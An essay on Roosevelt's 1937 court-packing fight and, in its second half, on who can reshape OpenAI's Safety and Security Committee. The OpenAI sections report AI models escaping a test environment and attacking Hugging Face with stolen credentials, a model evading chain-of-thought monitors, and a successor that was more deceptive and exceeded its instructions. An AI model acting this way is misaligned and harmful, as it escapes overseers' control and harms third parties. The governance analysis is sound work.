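James Roosevelt, the president's eldest son and his secretary during the court fight, later called the bill "dead on arrival". Many historians agree, and Cushman collects their views. James MacGregor Burns concluded in 1956 that the bill probably never had a chance. Lionel Patenaude thought in 1970 that Hatton Sumners's opposition in the House was probably enough to defeat it. Marian McKenna treats the chief justice's letter, the Court's favourable rulings, Willis Van Devanter's retirement and Joseph Robinson's death as stages in an inevitable defeat.

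People were less certain at the time that the plan would fail. In mid-February 1937 Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, gave the bill no better than an even chance in the Senate, which was poor for a president with so large a majority but not hopeless. Keck (2020), in *The History and Legitimacy of Court Expansion*, thinks the plan would probably have passed if events had gone differently. The historians' case is strong for the bill as Roosevelt wrote it, with six new justices at once, but weaker for a smaller increase, which he could have had several chances to accept.

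### The compromises Roosevelt refused

Cushman's *Court-packing and compromise* traces these compromise offers from the first week. On 8 February Senator Key Pittman proposed an eleven-member Court to Attorney General Homer Cummings. On 20 February Vice President John Nance Garner, Robinson and Henry Ashurst urged Roosevelt to settle for two or three extra justices, and he laughed at them. After the Court upheld the main labour relations law on 12 April, Robinson told one of the president's advisers, "I can get him a couple of extra justices tomorrow." Roosevelt refused, and refused again in May after Senate leaders had warned his son that the full bill lacked the votes.

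Roosevelt did not authorise Robinson to look for a compromise until 3 June. By then the opposition's leaders had agreed not to discuss one, and the Judiciary Committee had rejected six compromise proposals, including one for an eleven-member Court.

A small increase in the number of justices probably could have passed the Senate in the spring of 1937. Its chances in the House are harder to judge, because Sumners still controlled the House committee. Time's *The Presidency*, a report from that summer, said that a two-judge compromise would easily have won in April, and Robinson, the Senate majority leader, evidently agreed. Burton Wheeler had threatened to filibuster all summer against even two new justices, but he later told Cummings that the two sides might have settled the fight "half a dozen times".

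Cushman thinks Roosevelt's refusals were more rational than historians often suggest when they blame stubbornness or overconfidence. Cummings's papers show that the administration believed it needed at least six appointments for a working liberal majority, and arithmetic gives the same number. In February Roosevelt could rely on the three liberals, but the other six justices were in doubt. Two additions would have given him five votes out of eleven. Four would have given him a 7–6 majority, which he would lose if one supporter changed sides. Six was the smallest number that would preserve his majority after one defection, which would reduce it from 9–6 to 8–7.

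Roosevelt's reasoning for refusing to settle for two additional justices became less persuasive after 12 April. If Charles Evans Hughes and Owen Roberts kept voting with the three liberals, two more justices would have made the division seven to four, so his refusal made sense only if he doubted that Hughes and Roberts would keep doing so.

### What the polls recorded

Roosevelt had won re-election in November 1936 by 523 electoral votes to 8, but his court plan was less popular with voters. Gallup's *A Supreme Court Power Play* reports that a month after the announcement, 47 percent of Americans favoured the plan and 53 percent opposed it, and that the public stayed closely divided for several months. According to Cushman, no Gallup or Roper poll found majority support for the plan. Letters to Congress heavily opposed it, and it got little help from farm groups or trade unions, which had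 gained a lot from the New Deal.

People could like Roosevelt's laws and still dislike his plan to add justices to the Court. In November 1936, 68 percent of those polled favoured the compulsory old-age insurance in the Social Security Act, one of the laws the Court was about to review.

In *Public Opinion and the U.S. Supreme Court* (1987), the political scientist Gregory Caldeira analysed eighteen national Gallup surveys taken between 3 February and 10 June 1937. The surveys came about once a week, often enough to compare opinion before and after particular events. Caldeira found that the justices' own behaviour and press coverage had a crucial influence on public attitudes to the Court.

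It is hard to separate causes with only eighteen poll readings, because Roosevelt's radio address, Hughes's letter, three sets of favourable rulings and Van Devanter's retirement all fell within eleven weeks, and newspapers covered them all. A senator could also have voted either way with the public split 47 to 53. The polls probably mattered because they made opposition safe. A Democrat could oppose a president who had just won 46 of 48 states without also opposing most voters.

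### The timing of Roberts's vote

The best-known explanation for the plan's defeat is that the Court saved itself by giving way, the "switch in time that saved nine". On 29 March 1937, in West Coast Hotel v. Parrish, it upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women by five votes to four. Ten months earlier it had struck down New York's minimum wage by the same margin. Felix Frankfurter, then a law professor and later a justice, called the change a "somersault". Roberts was the only justice in both majorities.

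Roberts voted to uphold the law in Parrish before Roosevelt announced the court-packing plan, so the announcement cannot have prompted his vote. According to Ho and Quinn's *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?* (2010), the justices split four to four in a private vote on 19 December 1936. Stone, one of the three liberals, was ill, and his colleagues expected him to cast the fifth vote for the law when he returned. He came back only days before Roosevelt announced the plan on 5 February. The justices then delayed the decision until late March to avoid appearing to yield.

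The plan was still secret in December, so it cannot explain Roberts's vote. In a later memorandum, Roberts gave a legal reason for the vote: the Court had been asked to overrule its 1923 precedent against minimum wages in Parrish, but not in the New York case. Frankfurter, who had since come to defend Roberts, published the memorandum in 1955, after Roberts's death.

But the December vote came more than six weeks after the election, and Roberts could have seen that the Court was in political danger without knowing about a particular bill. Parrish was also only one case. The Court upheld the labour relations law on 12 April and the Social Security Act on 24 May, and it decided both after Roosevelt had made his threat public.

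Cushman answers that the threat was weak by then, because opponents had enough senators for a filibuster by late February. That is a good reply for six new justices, but it doesn't cover the two that Robinson was still offering in mid-April. The justices also could not have been sure that Congress would leave the Court alone.

### Measuring the shift

Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn asked the narrower question of whether Roberts's votes changed abruptly at all. They collected all 334 non-unanimous cases from Cardozo's arrival in early 1932 to Hughes's retirement in June 1941, a total of 2,813 votes by fourteen justices.

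The method places the justices along a line according to how often they voted together, so nobody has to decide beforehand which outcomes were liberal. The probability that justice *j* joins the majority in case *k* is Φ(*a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*x*ⱼ), where *x*ⱼ is the justice's position on the line, *a*ₖ reflects how united the Court was in that case, and *b*ₖ measures how closely the split followed the usual division. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A case that produced unusual alliances gets a *b*ₖ near zero, so it has little effect on the justices' positions. In one murder appeal, for example, Stone and Cardozo sided with the arch-conservative James McReynolds while Brandeis joined two conservatives in dissent.

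The raw counts already show the pattern. A Supreme Court term begins in October, so the 1936 term includes the decisions of spring 1937.

| Term | Divided cases | Roberts agreed with all three liberals | Roberts agreed with all four conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (from Cardozo's arrival) | 12 | 75% | 25% |
| 1932 | 29 | 48% | 41% |
| 1933 | 27 | 37% | 52% |
| 1934 | 22 | 23% | 64% |
| 1935 | 28 | 18% | 68% |
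| 1936 | 33 | 73% | 18% |

Roberts moved away from the liberals over four years, then moved back toward them in one. None of the earlier term-to-term changes was statistically significant, but the move back was almost certainly not due to chance. In the 21 divided cases from Parrish to the end of the term, he and Brandeis disagreed only twice, both times when Roberts dissented alone.

Ho and Quinn looked for the turning point by rerunning the model 61 times, each time treating a different case between 1934 and Parrish as the moment of change. When they repeated this without the 1936 term, they found no sign of a move to the left. The shift most probably came at the start of that term, soon after the election and several cases before the Court announced Parrish. They conclude that the 1936 landslide fits the votes better than the court-packing plan does. They also found weaker signs of a similar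 shift by Hughes.

The shift also seems to have been temporary, with Roberts drifting back to the right after 1937. This finding is less certain because Roosevelt appointed five justices in the next three terms. With so few earlier justices left for comparison, it is hard to tell statistically whether Roberts moved or the rest of the court did.

### Was the law already changing?

Cushman and other scholars who stress legal reasoning trace the change to Nebbia v. New York (1934), in which Roberts wrote the five-to-four opinion upholding state control of milk prices. He dropped the rule that states could regulate prices only in businesses "affected with a public interest", which had made minimum wage laws hard to defend. On this view, Parrish completed a change that Roberts had begun three years earlier.

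The same scholars point out that Congress drafted the laws of 1935 more carefully than the early New Deal laws, and that the government brought better cases. Seven justices, including the conservatives Van Devanter and George Sutherland, voted to uphold the old-age pensions in the Social Security Act, so that ruling didn't depend on any justice switching sides. The Court also struck down much of the New Deal in the two years after the Democrats' large gains in the 1934 elections, which suggests that elections didn't move the Court.

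These arguments explain particular decisions better than they explain the sudden change in the table. If doctrine had been moving steadily since Nebbia, Roberts should have agreed with the liberals more often in 1934 and 1935, but he agreed with them less. Better advocacy doesn't explain the change well either, because Stanley Reed took over as the government's chief advocate before the Court in March 1935 and Roberts's votes didn't move for another year and a half. Ho and Quinn do not claim to have settled why he changed, since their data record the justices' votes and not their reasons.

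The election is the most likely single cause of the timing, and Nebbia helps explain how Roberts could change sides on wages without abandoning everything he had written. The bill came too late to cause the first vote. Nobody has been able to show whether it helped keep Roberts and Hughes voting that way that spring.

### A lost bill and a changed Court

Roosevelt wanted the bill so that he would get different rulings, and he had begun to get them before the Senate committee voted. Vladeck, in *The Switch in Time That Saved Nine*, notes that the bill was defeated months after *Parrish*, when anyone watching the Court could see that most of the reason for packing it had gone. Hugo Black replaced Van Devanter in August 1937, and by 1940 Roosevelt had named five of the nine justices. Ho and Quinn attribute the Court's long-term change overwhelmingly to these appointments. Roberts, who had been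 at the centre of the Court in 1936, soon became its most conservative member.

A leader can lose a fight over a reviewing body's membership and still get the decisions they wanted. The number of seats on the Supreme Court stayed the same in 1937, so counting seats would miss the change in its decisions. A threat can work without being carried out, although the dates make it impossible to say how much of that change was due to Roosevelt's threat to add justices.

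The fight still hurt Roosevelt politically. Cushman writes that it brought conservative Democrats and Republicans together in a lasting alliance as the economy slid back into recession. Leuchtenburg thinks this helped to blunt the most important drive for social reform in American history. A politician who remembered 1937 would have had good reason not to try packing the Court again, whether or not he thought it was wrong.

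### Where packing succeeded

Several governments have since enlarged a high court that stood in their way.

| Court | Seats | Route | A later ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1990 | 5 to 9 | Ordinary law | Upheld the president's decree turning bank deposits into government bonds (December 1990) |
| Venezuela, 2004 | 20 to 32 | Law passed by a single-chamber assembly, which then chose the judges by simple majority | Annulled a 2002 decision in favour of officers accused over a coup attempt (March 2005) |
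| Turkey, 2010 | 11, plus 4 substitutes, to 17 | Constitutional amendment and referendum | Overturned the government's block on Twitter (April 2014) |
| Hungary, 2011 | 11 to 15 | Constitutional change by a two-thirds majority in parliament | Struck down the government's voter registration rules (January 2013) |

Venezuela is the clearest example of packing followed by a reversal. In August 2002, its Supreme Tribunal declined to put senior officers on trial over that April's attempt to overthrow President Hugo Chávez. In December 2004, the assembly filled the twelve new seats and five vacancies. Within three months, the tribunal's constitutional chamber annulled the 2002 ruling.

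In Argentina, two justices resigned around the time of the expansion, so President Carlos Menem appointed six of the nine members. Argentines came to call his supporters on the Court the "automatic majority". In 2006, Argentina's Congress passed a law to return the Court to five members.

The Turkish and Hungarian courts were less obedient at first. Turkey's government had a strong motive to change its court, because in 2008 six of the eleven judges voted to ban the governing party, one short of the number required. Yet the enlarged court still ruled against the government in a case about Twitter. Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, rewrote the procedure for nominating judges in 2010. When the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay that autumn, parliament took away most of the Court's power to review tax and budget laws. Parliament added seats to the Court afterwards,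 and Fidesz's nominees became a majority only in 2013. When the Court still ruled independently, parliament amended the constitution again.

American states change the size of their supreme courts more readily than Congress changes the size of the federal one. In 2016, Arizona went from five justices to seven and Georgia from seven to nine, both by ordinary legislation. Marin Levy, a law professor whose work SCOTUSblog discusses, uses the recent history of such changes to inform the national debate. Neither state's expansion led to as clear a reversal as Venezuela's. A growing caseload is also a more believable reason for adding judges in a state than it was at the federal level in 1937.

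In all four countries the government needed somebody else's consent, as Roosevelt did, and got it because its own legislators stayed loyal. Roosevelt's party also had enough seats, but he lost because so many Democrats would not follow him. Making the changes in public did not stop the four governments either, and 58 percent of Turkish voters approved their country's change. We can't tell from four successes how often such attempts fail, but they do show that a formal requirement for consent is a weak protection when one disciplined party controls the people who give it.

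### How old is the American norm?

Many lawyers think an unwritten norm against legislators adding seats to win cases has helped keep the Court at nine since 1869. They disagree about how old the norm is.

Braver (2020) argues in *The Myth of Recurrent Court-Packing* that supporters of court-packing have misread the history. In a longer article, *Court-Packing: An American Tradition?*, Braver (2020) examines every increase and decrease in the Court's size and rejects the usual view that packing has ample precedent. Braver argues that earlier changes carried few of the dangers that packing would carry today. If that is right, Roosevelt was breaking with tradition in 1937.

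Tara Leigh Grove, another law professor, argues instead in *The Origins (and Fragility) of Judicial Independence* that many officials once regarded changing the Court's size as a legitimate and even desirable check on judges, and that politicians only gradually came to treat it as unacceptable. It follows that later politicians could come to accept it again. Keck's view is closer to Grove's than to Braver's, since Keck describes proposals to change the Court's size and powers as a recurring feature of its history.

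Braver seems right that earlier Congresses had not done quite what Roosevelt proposed, and Grove seems right that the barrier to court packing was weak until Roosevelt's defeat strengthened it. *Some notes on court packing then and now* (2017) recounts that the Senate Judiciary Committee declared that "constitutionally" the bill could have no sanction, even though nothing in the Constitution's text forbade it. Senators who argued this way believed the bill broke an existing rule, not just that it was unwise. But Roosevelt, a skilled politician, thought he could break that rule, and in July Robinson was still claiming a majority for a milder version of the bill.

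The norm against packing the Court may be weakening again. After the 2020 election, Braver wrote that packing was unlikely any time soon because Democrats would lack a substantial Senate majority, a reason based on votes rather than principle. The Cato Institute (2026) has published a set of arguments for packing the Court, including that a constitutional amendment allowing it only once would limit retaliation. The UnPopulist published a reply to a proposal to pair new seats with term limits, which would eventually undo the expansion. The reply's author was unpersuaded, partly because future packing seemed less inevitable than the proposal assumed. Debate over such terms suggests that packing is no longer considered unthinkable.

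### The constraints that the evidence supports

Six constraints have some support from 1937 or from the later cases, though they differ a good deal in strength.

1. Consent of a separate body. Roosevelt could not add a seat without both houses of Congress. This made the other constraints possible, but governments in Argentina, Venezuela and Hungary met similar requirements easily.
2. Defection by allies. This is the clearest difference between 1937 and the successful cases. It depends on people who can afford to disagree with their leader, as senators with six-year terms could.
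3. Delay. Time let opponents organise, and it let the rulings and a vacancy arrive before a vote. It works only if the existing membership stays in place meanwhile.
4. Publicity. Open debate exposed the weakness of Roosevelt's stated reason and showed wavering Democrats that the public was divided. In Turkey a public vote approved the change.
5. A reply from the body under attack. Hughes's letter damaged Roosevelt's credibility, and Caldeira's polls suggest that the justices' conduct affected their support. Neither would have counted for much if Congress had not been free to act on it.
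6. Loss of motive. Once the Court began to uphold the New Deal, Roosevelt's allies had less reason to keep fighting. This protected the Court's nine seats, but if the justices changed their votes out of fear, it did so at the cost of their independence.

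## Who can change OpenAI's safety committee, and how has it been changed?

Roosevelt needed Congress's consent to add even one justice. OpenAI's safety board, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

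The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company overlap almost completely. In 2026 Inside Philanthropy reported that Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, was the only Foundation director without a vote on the company's board. Nearly everyone with a say over who reviews OpenAI's models therefore also helped govern the company.

### What California and Delaware obtained

OpenAI restructured into its present form in October 2025. The attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, supervise charities and could have opposed the restructuring. Both agreed not to object in exchange for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, contains the commitments made to California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises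 those made to Delaware, which are largely the same.

Under both sets of terms, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. California also required a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. On those matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests.

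Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company's stockholders can dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocacy groups critical of the restructuring. Stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

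The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The chair may observe all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its members. At least one more Foundation director had to be off the company's board by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. The committee's other members may serve on both boards.

How much warning California's attorney general receives depends on what OpenAI wants to change.

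| Change | Notice under the MOU |
|---|---|
| Change of control of the company | 21 days, in writing |
| Change to the company's mission | 21 days, in writing |
| Loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors | 21 days, in writing |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | 21 days, in writing |
| Material change to the committee's authority | In advance, but with no stated length |
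| Material amendment to the contract behind the committee's approval right | A copy, "promptly" |
| Adding, replacing or removing committee members | None stated |

Delaware also receives 21 days' notice of the first three changes, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The Delaware attorney general's office describes a broader promise of advance notice for "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover a large change to the committee's membership.

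### What the documents leave open

Neither the MOU nor Delaware's summary specifies who appoints the committee's members, how many there are, how long they serve, the quorum, the voting rule or the grounds for removal. A Delaware board ordinarily chooses its own committees, so the Foundation's directors can presumably add or drop members on their own. The MOU names Kolter as chair only as of when the restructuring took effect and does not protect his place after that. It also refers to "any successor committee", so its drafters allowed for the committee's replacement.

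Some of the missing rules may be in the unpublished resolution that gives the committee its powers, a "Unanimous Written Consent" signed by every director and dated 15 September 2024. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to release it.

The MOU describes the committee's power both as a right to approve the company's actions and as an authority to halt releases, and the published terms leave unclear which applies. The difference matters most when the committee is divided or short of members. A tied vote or the lack of a quorum would stop a release if the company needs approval, but not if the committee has to order a halt.

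Changing the quorum or voting rule might count as a material change to the committee's authority, which would require some notice. Replacing members probably would not count as one. OpenAI must give California three weeks' notice before moving its headquarters to another state, but the terms don't state any notice requirement for replacing most of the committee, which can stop a release. It is unclear whether the attorneys general could enforce the terms in court.

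### The board that removed Sam Altman

The committee did not yet exist in November 2023, when the nonprofit's whole board reviewed the company's leaders. The board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

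Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move there unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed the letter too and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. By 22 November the two sides had agreed that Altman would come back as chief executive. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman regained his board seat the following March, when three more new directors also joined.

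In 2023, directors were removed and appointed after the board decided against the chief executive. Formally, the outgoing directors chose to leave, since nobody else could vote them out. In practice, the staff and Microsoft forced the outcome by threatening to leave them in charge of a company with no employees. Whereas Roosevelt's allies deserted him in 1937, here the board lost the support of one of its own majority and almost the entire workforce. Most of its members were gone within a week.

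OpenAI came closest to packing when new members replaced directors who had dismissed Altman, and the dismissal was reversed. It is less clear that the dismissal was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or security. Toner, one of the replaced directors, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts can be true, but neither describes a board decision about a particular model.

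The board kept its formal powers after Altman returned. Zeff, in *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman*, reported that under guidelines OpenAI released at the time, the new directors could still overrule him, including on whether to release a system smarter than humans. But they had just seen what happened to directors who used their power against him. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law review article that opens with the crisis, discusses requiring AI startups to have a board committee on security and safety. OpenAI set up its own committee six months after the crisis.

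### A committee with the chief executive on it

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had neglected "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products".

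On 28 May the board announced the Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI (2024), four directors would lead it: Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees would also serve, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, security and alignment science. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June after becoming a director. Six of the ten members, including Altman, the chief executive, worked for the company whose safety decisions they were reviewing.

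The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a ninety-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. The board had created the committee and chosen all its members, but it had no earlier committee to pack and no known adverse ruling to reverse. The departures of the safety leaders were a more obvious motive for creating it. Fortune noted at the time that Leike's criticisms could draw scrutiny to Altman's place on the committee.

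### Altman leaves and Kolter takes the chair

Altman was on the committee for less than four months. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Taylor and all five employees left along with Altman, though the headline of Morris (2024), *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, names only him.

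The committee also gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns. But the committee shared oversight of launches with the full board, and Altman still sat on that board, so he kept some influence over launches.

The board changed the committee's membership, size and mandate at once. It acted on the committee's own recommendations, and every director, including Altman, must have agreed, because the resolution defining the new powers was unanimous. There is no sign that the committee had ruled against OpenAI beforehand. It had reviewed the safety tests for o1, a new model, and OpenAI had released the model. The changes were also the opposite of packing, since they took votes away from the people under review.

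But the same board could presumably undo those changes. The directors needed no outside consent to make the committee independent in September 2024, and no public agreement yet prevented them from putting Altman back on it.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have left the committee with much less to oversee. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have become a separate charity working in areas such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit would have had no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder.

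OpenAI's proposal to end the nonprofit's control of the company did not mention abolishing the safety committee. But if the committee had stayed with the nonprofit, it would have had little authority over the company's releases unless OpenAI gave it some by contract. After pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, and the restructuring took effect on 28 October.

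The restructuring changed the committee's mandate. OpenAI's directors approved the change, but for the first time, someone outside the company could refuse consent. The two attorneys general kept the committee within the nonprofit, wrote its power to halt releases into their agreements and removed its chair from the company's board. OpenAI sought the restructuring mainly for commercial reasons, and no adverse ruling by the committee is known to have prompted it.

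The restructuring also gave the Foundation about 26 percent of the company's common stock, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that the right to more shares could bias the committee toward speed. The committee members do not receive the money themselves, and the directors must ignore the company's finances when they decide safety questions. But the Foundation's funding for charitable work depends on the share price, so it has a reason to prefer committee members who seldom hold back a product.

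### An addition in September 2026

Kolter's committee had four members when the Associated Press interviewed him. It gained another member after the most serious safety incident in OpenAI's history.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain describes the incident using OpenAI's technical report and news accounts. About 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI staff had connected suspicious activity with the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The company did not realise its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

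On 9 September, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation said he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second director from outside that board, about seven weeks before the deadline.

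Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. According to a footnote in the Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The footnote does not mention any limit on his votes at the SSC.

Christiano's appointment brought the committee to five members if all four existing members were still serving. The Foundation's board had used the power that Roosevelt wanted, adding a seat without anyone leaving, and it needed no outside approval. The appointment was an unlikely way to get more lenient rulings, although its timing might look suspicious because it came six days after OpenAI released a model that it had delayed on safety grounds. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk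 of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

Reversing a three-to-two vote on a five-member committee that decides by simple majority would take adding two members or replacing one. The Foundation's board could presumably do either without giving California 21 days' notice. It can also change its own membership. In July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Each now presumably has a vote on who serves on the committee.

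### What the committee has decided

Unlike the Supreme Court, the SSC does not usually announce its decisions. The best evidence about them is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a more commercial structure. He said the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back.

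These two delays are the only adverse rulings on releases that the committee is publicly known to have made. Kolter's testimony, as Not For Private Gain reports it, doesn't include their dates or the reasons for them, but they must have happened in or after September 2024, when the committee gained its power to delay releases. The only known change to its membership since then is Christiano's appointment, so on the public record, nobody has responded to either ruling by packing the committee.

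OpenAI's two most prominent release decisions of 2026 are harder to attribute. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cyberattack capabilities. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. It now concluded that the safeguards were sufficient.

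OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised limits. It also disclosed that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misconduct, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Safety boards exist to review decisions such as whether to release a model like this, but OpenAI wrote "we" throughout both posts and did not mention the committee. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, notes that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra but does not report how it voted. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

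At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its "seemingly unilateral decision" but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

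Either the committee approved Astra and blocked its successor, or management made one or both decisions and the committee agreed or never had to rule. Jain's public role makes it more likely that management made the GPT-6.1 decision, but the committee may still have requested it. Outsiders who don't know whether or when the committee ruled against the company cannot use timing as a sign of packing.

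### The people who inform the committee

A safety board can keep all its members and powers and still become less effective if it gets less information. The SSC relies heavily on OpenAI for that information. Under the 2024 arrangements, the company's leaders brief it on safety tests before major releases, and it has regular contact with the safety and security teams. Two disputes in 2026 were about those teams.

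The first was over the preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and divided its work among existing teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and added a company spokesperson's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

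The two accounts disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists, but in both, senior people are responsible for separate areas of risk and nobody seems to have lost a job. The practical question for the committee is whether anyone below Jain still assesses a model's dangers as a whole. Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team did. Jain may do so as head of safety, but then the committee would depend more heavily on one executive.

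The second dispute began around 1 October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. A week later the three published a letter to the SSC and two other groups with safety responsibilities. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story about techniques that could make Astra harder to monitor. They said they had stayed within their roles when dealing with outsiders, while the company was still writing its rules for the investigation.

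Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was his communications with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, and according to the letter, he coordinated that work with board members and senior executives. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She then accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

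OpenAI says the three broke clear rules. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. The company also did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident, which conflicts with what Korbak says he was told.

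The public evidence does not settle who is right. Companies have good reasons to control sensitive information, and OpenAI may know things about former employees that it cannot publish. The researchers' concern about the effect on their colleagues applies either way. If staff cannot tell which contacts with outsiders could get them fired, they may become more cautious about raising problems, and the committee would hear about fewer of them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They did not accuse the committee of any part in the firings.

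### How well has OpenAI kept its commitments?

In September 2026, before Christiano's appointment, the coalition Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI against twenty commitments the company had made to the attorneys general. The coalition includes lawyers and advocates from Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It is not neutral, because it regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but it gave reasons for each rating.

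| Rating | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The coalition rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. It could only presume that the committee had a contractual right of approval, since OpenAI had not published the contract. It also presumed that Kolter had the right to observe the company's board meetings. The coalition's many presumptions show that the public can check that the committee exists and who chairs it, but can check little about how it operates.

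One of the three possible failures concerned resources. OpenAI must give the Foundation the staff and other support it reasonably needs, but the coalition found no public evidence that anyone oversaw the company full time. The committee consisted of part-time directors, and the Foundation had not appointed a chief executive. At the trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than the coalition thinks. But it is in tension with an agreement that makes a nonprofit committee responsible for reviewing the company's safety decisions.

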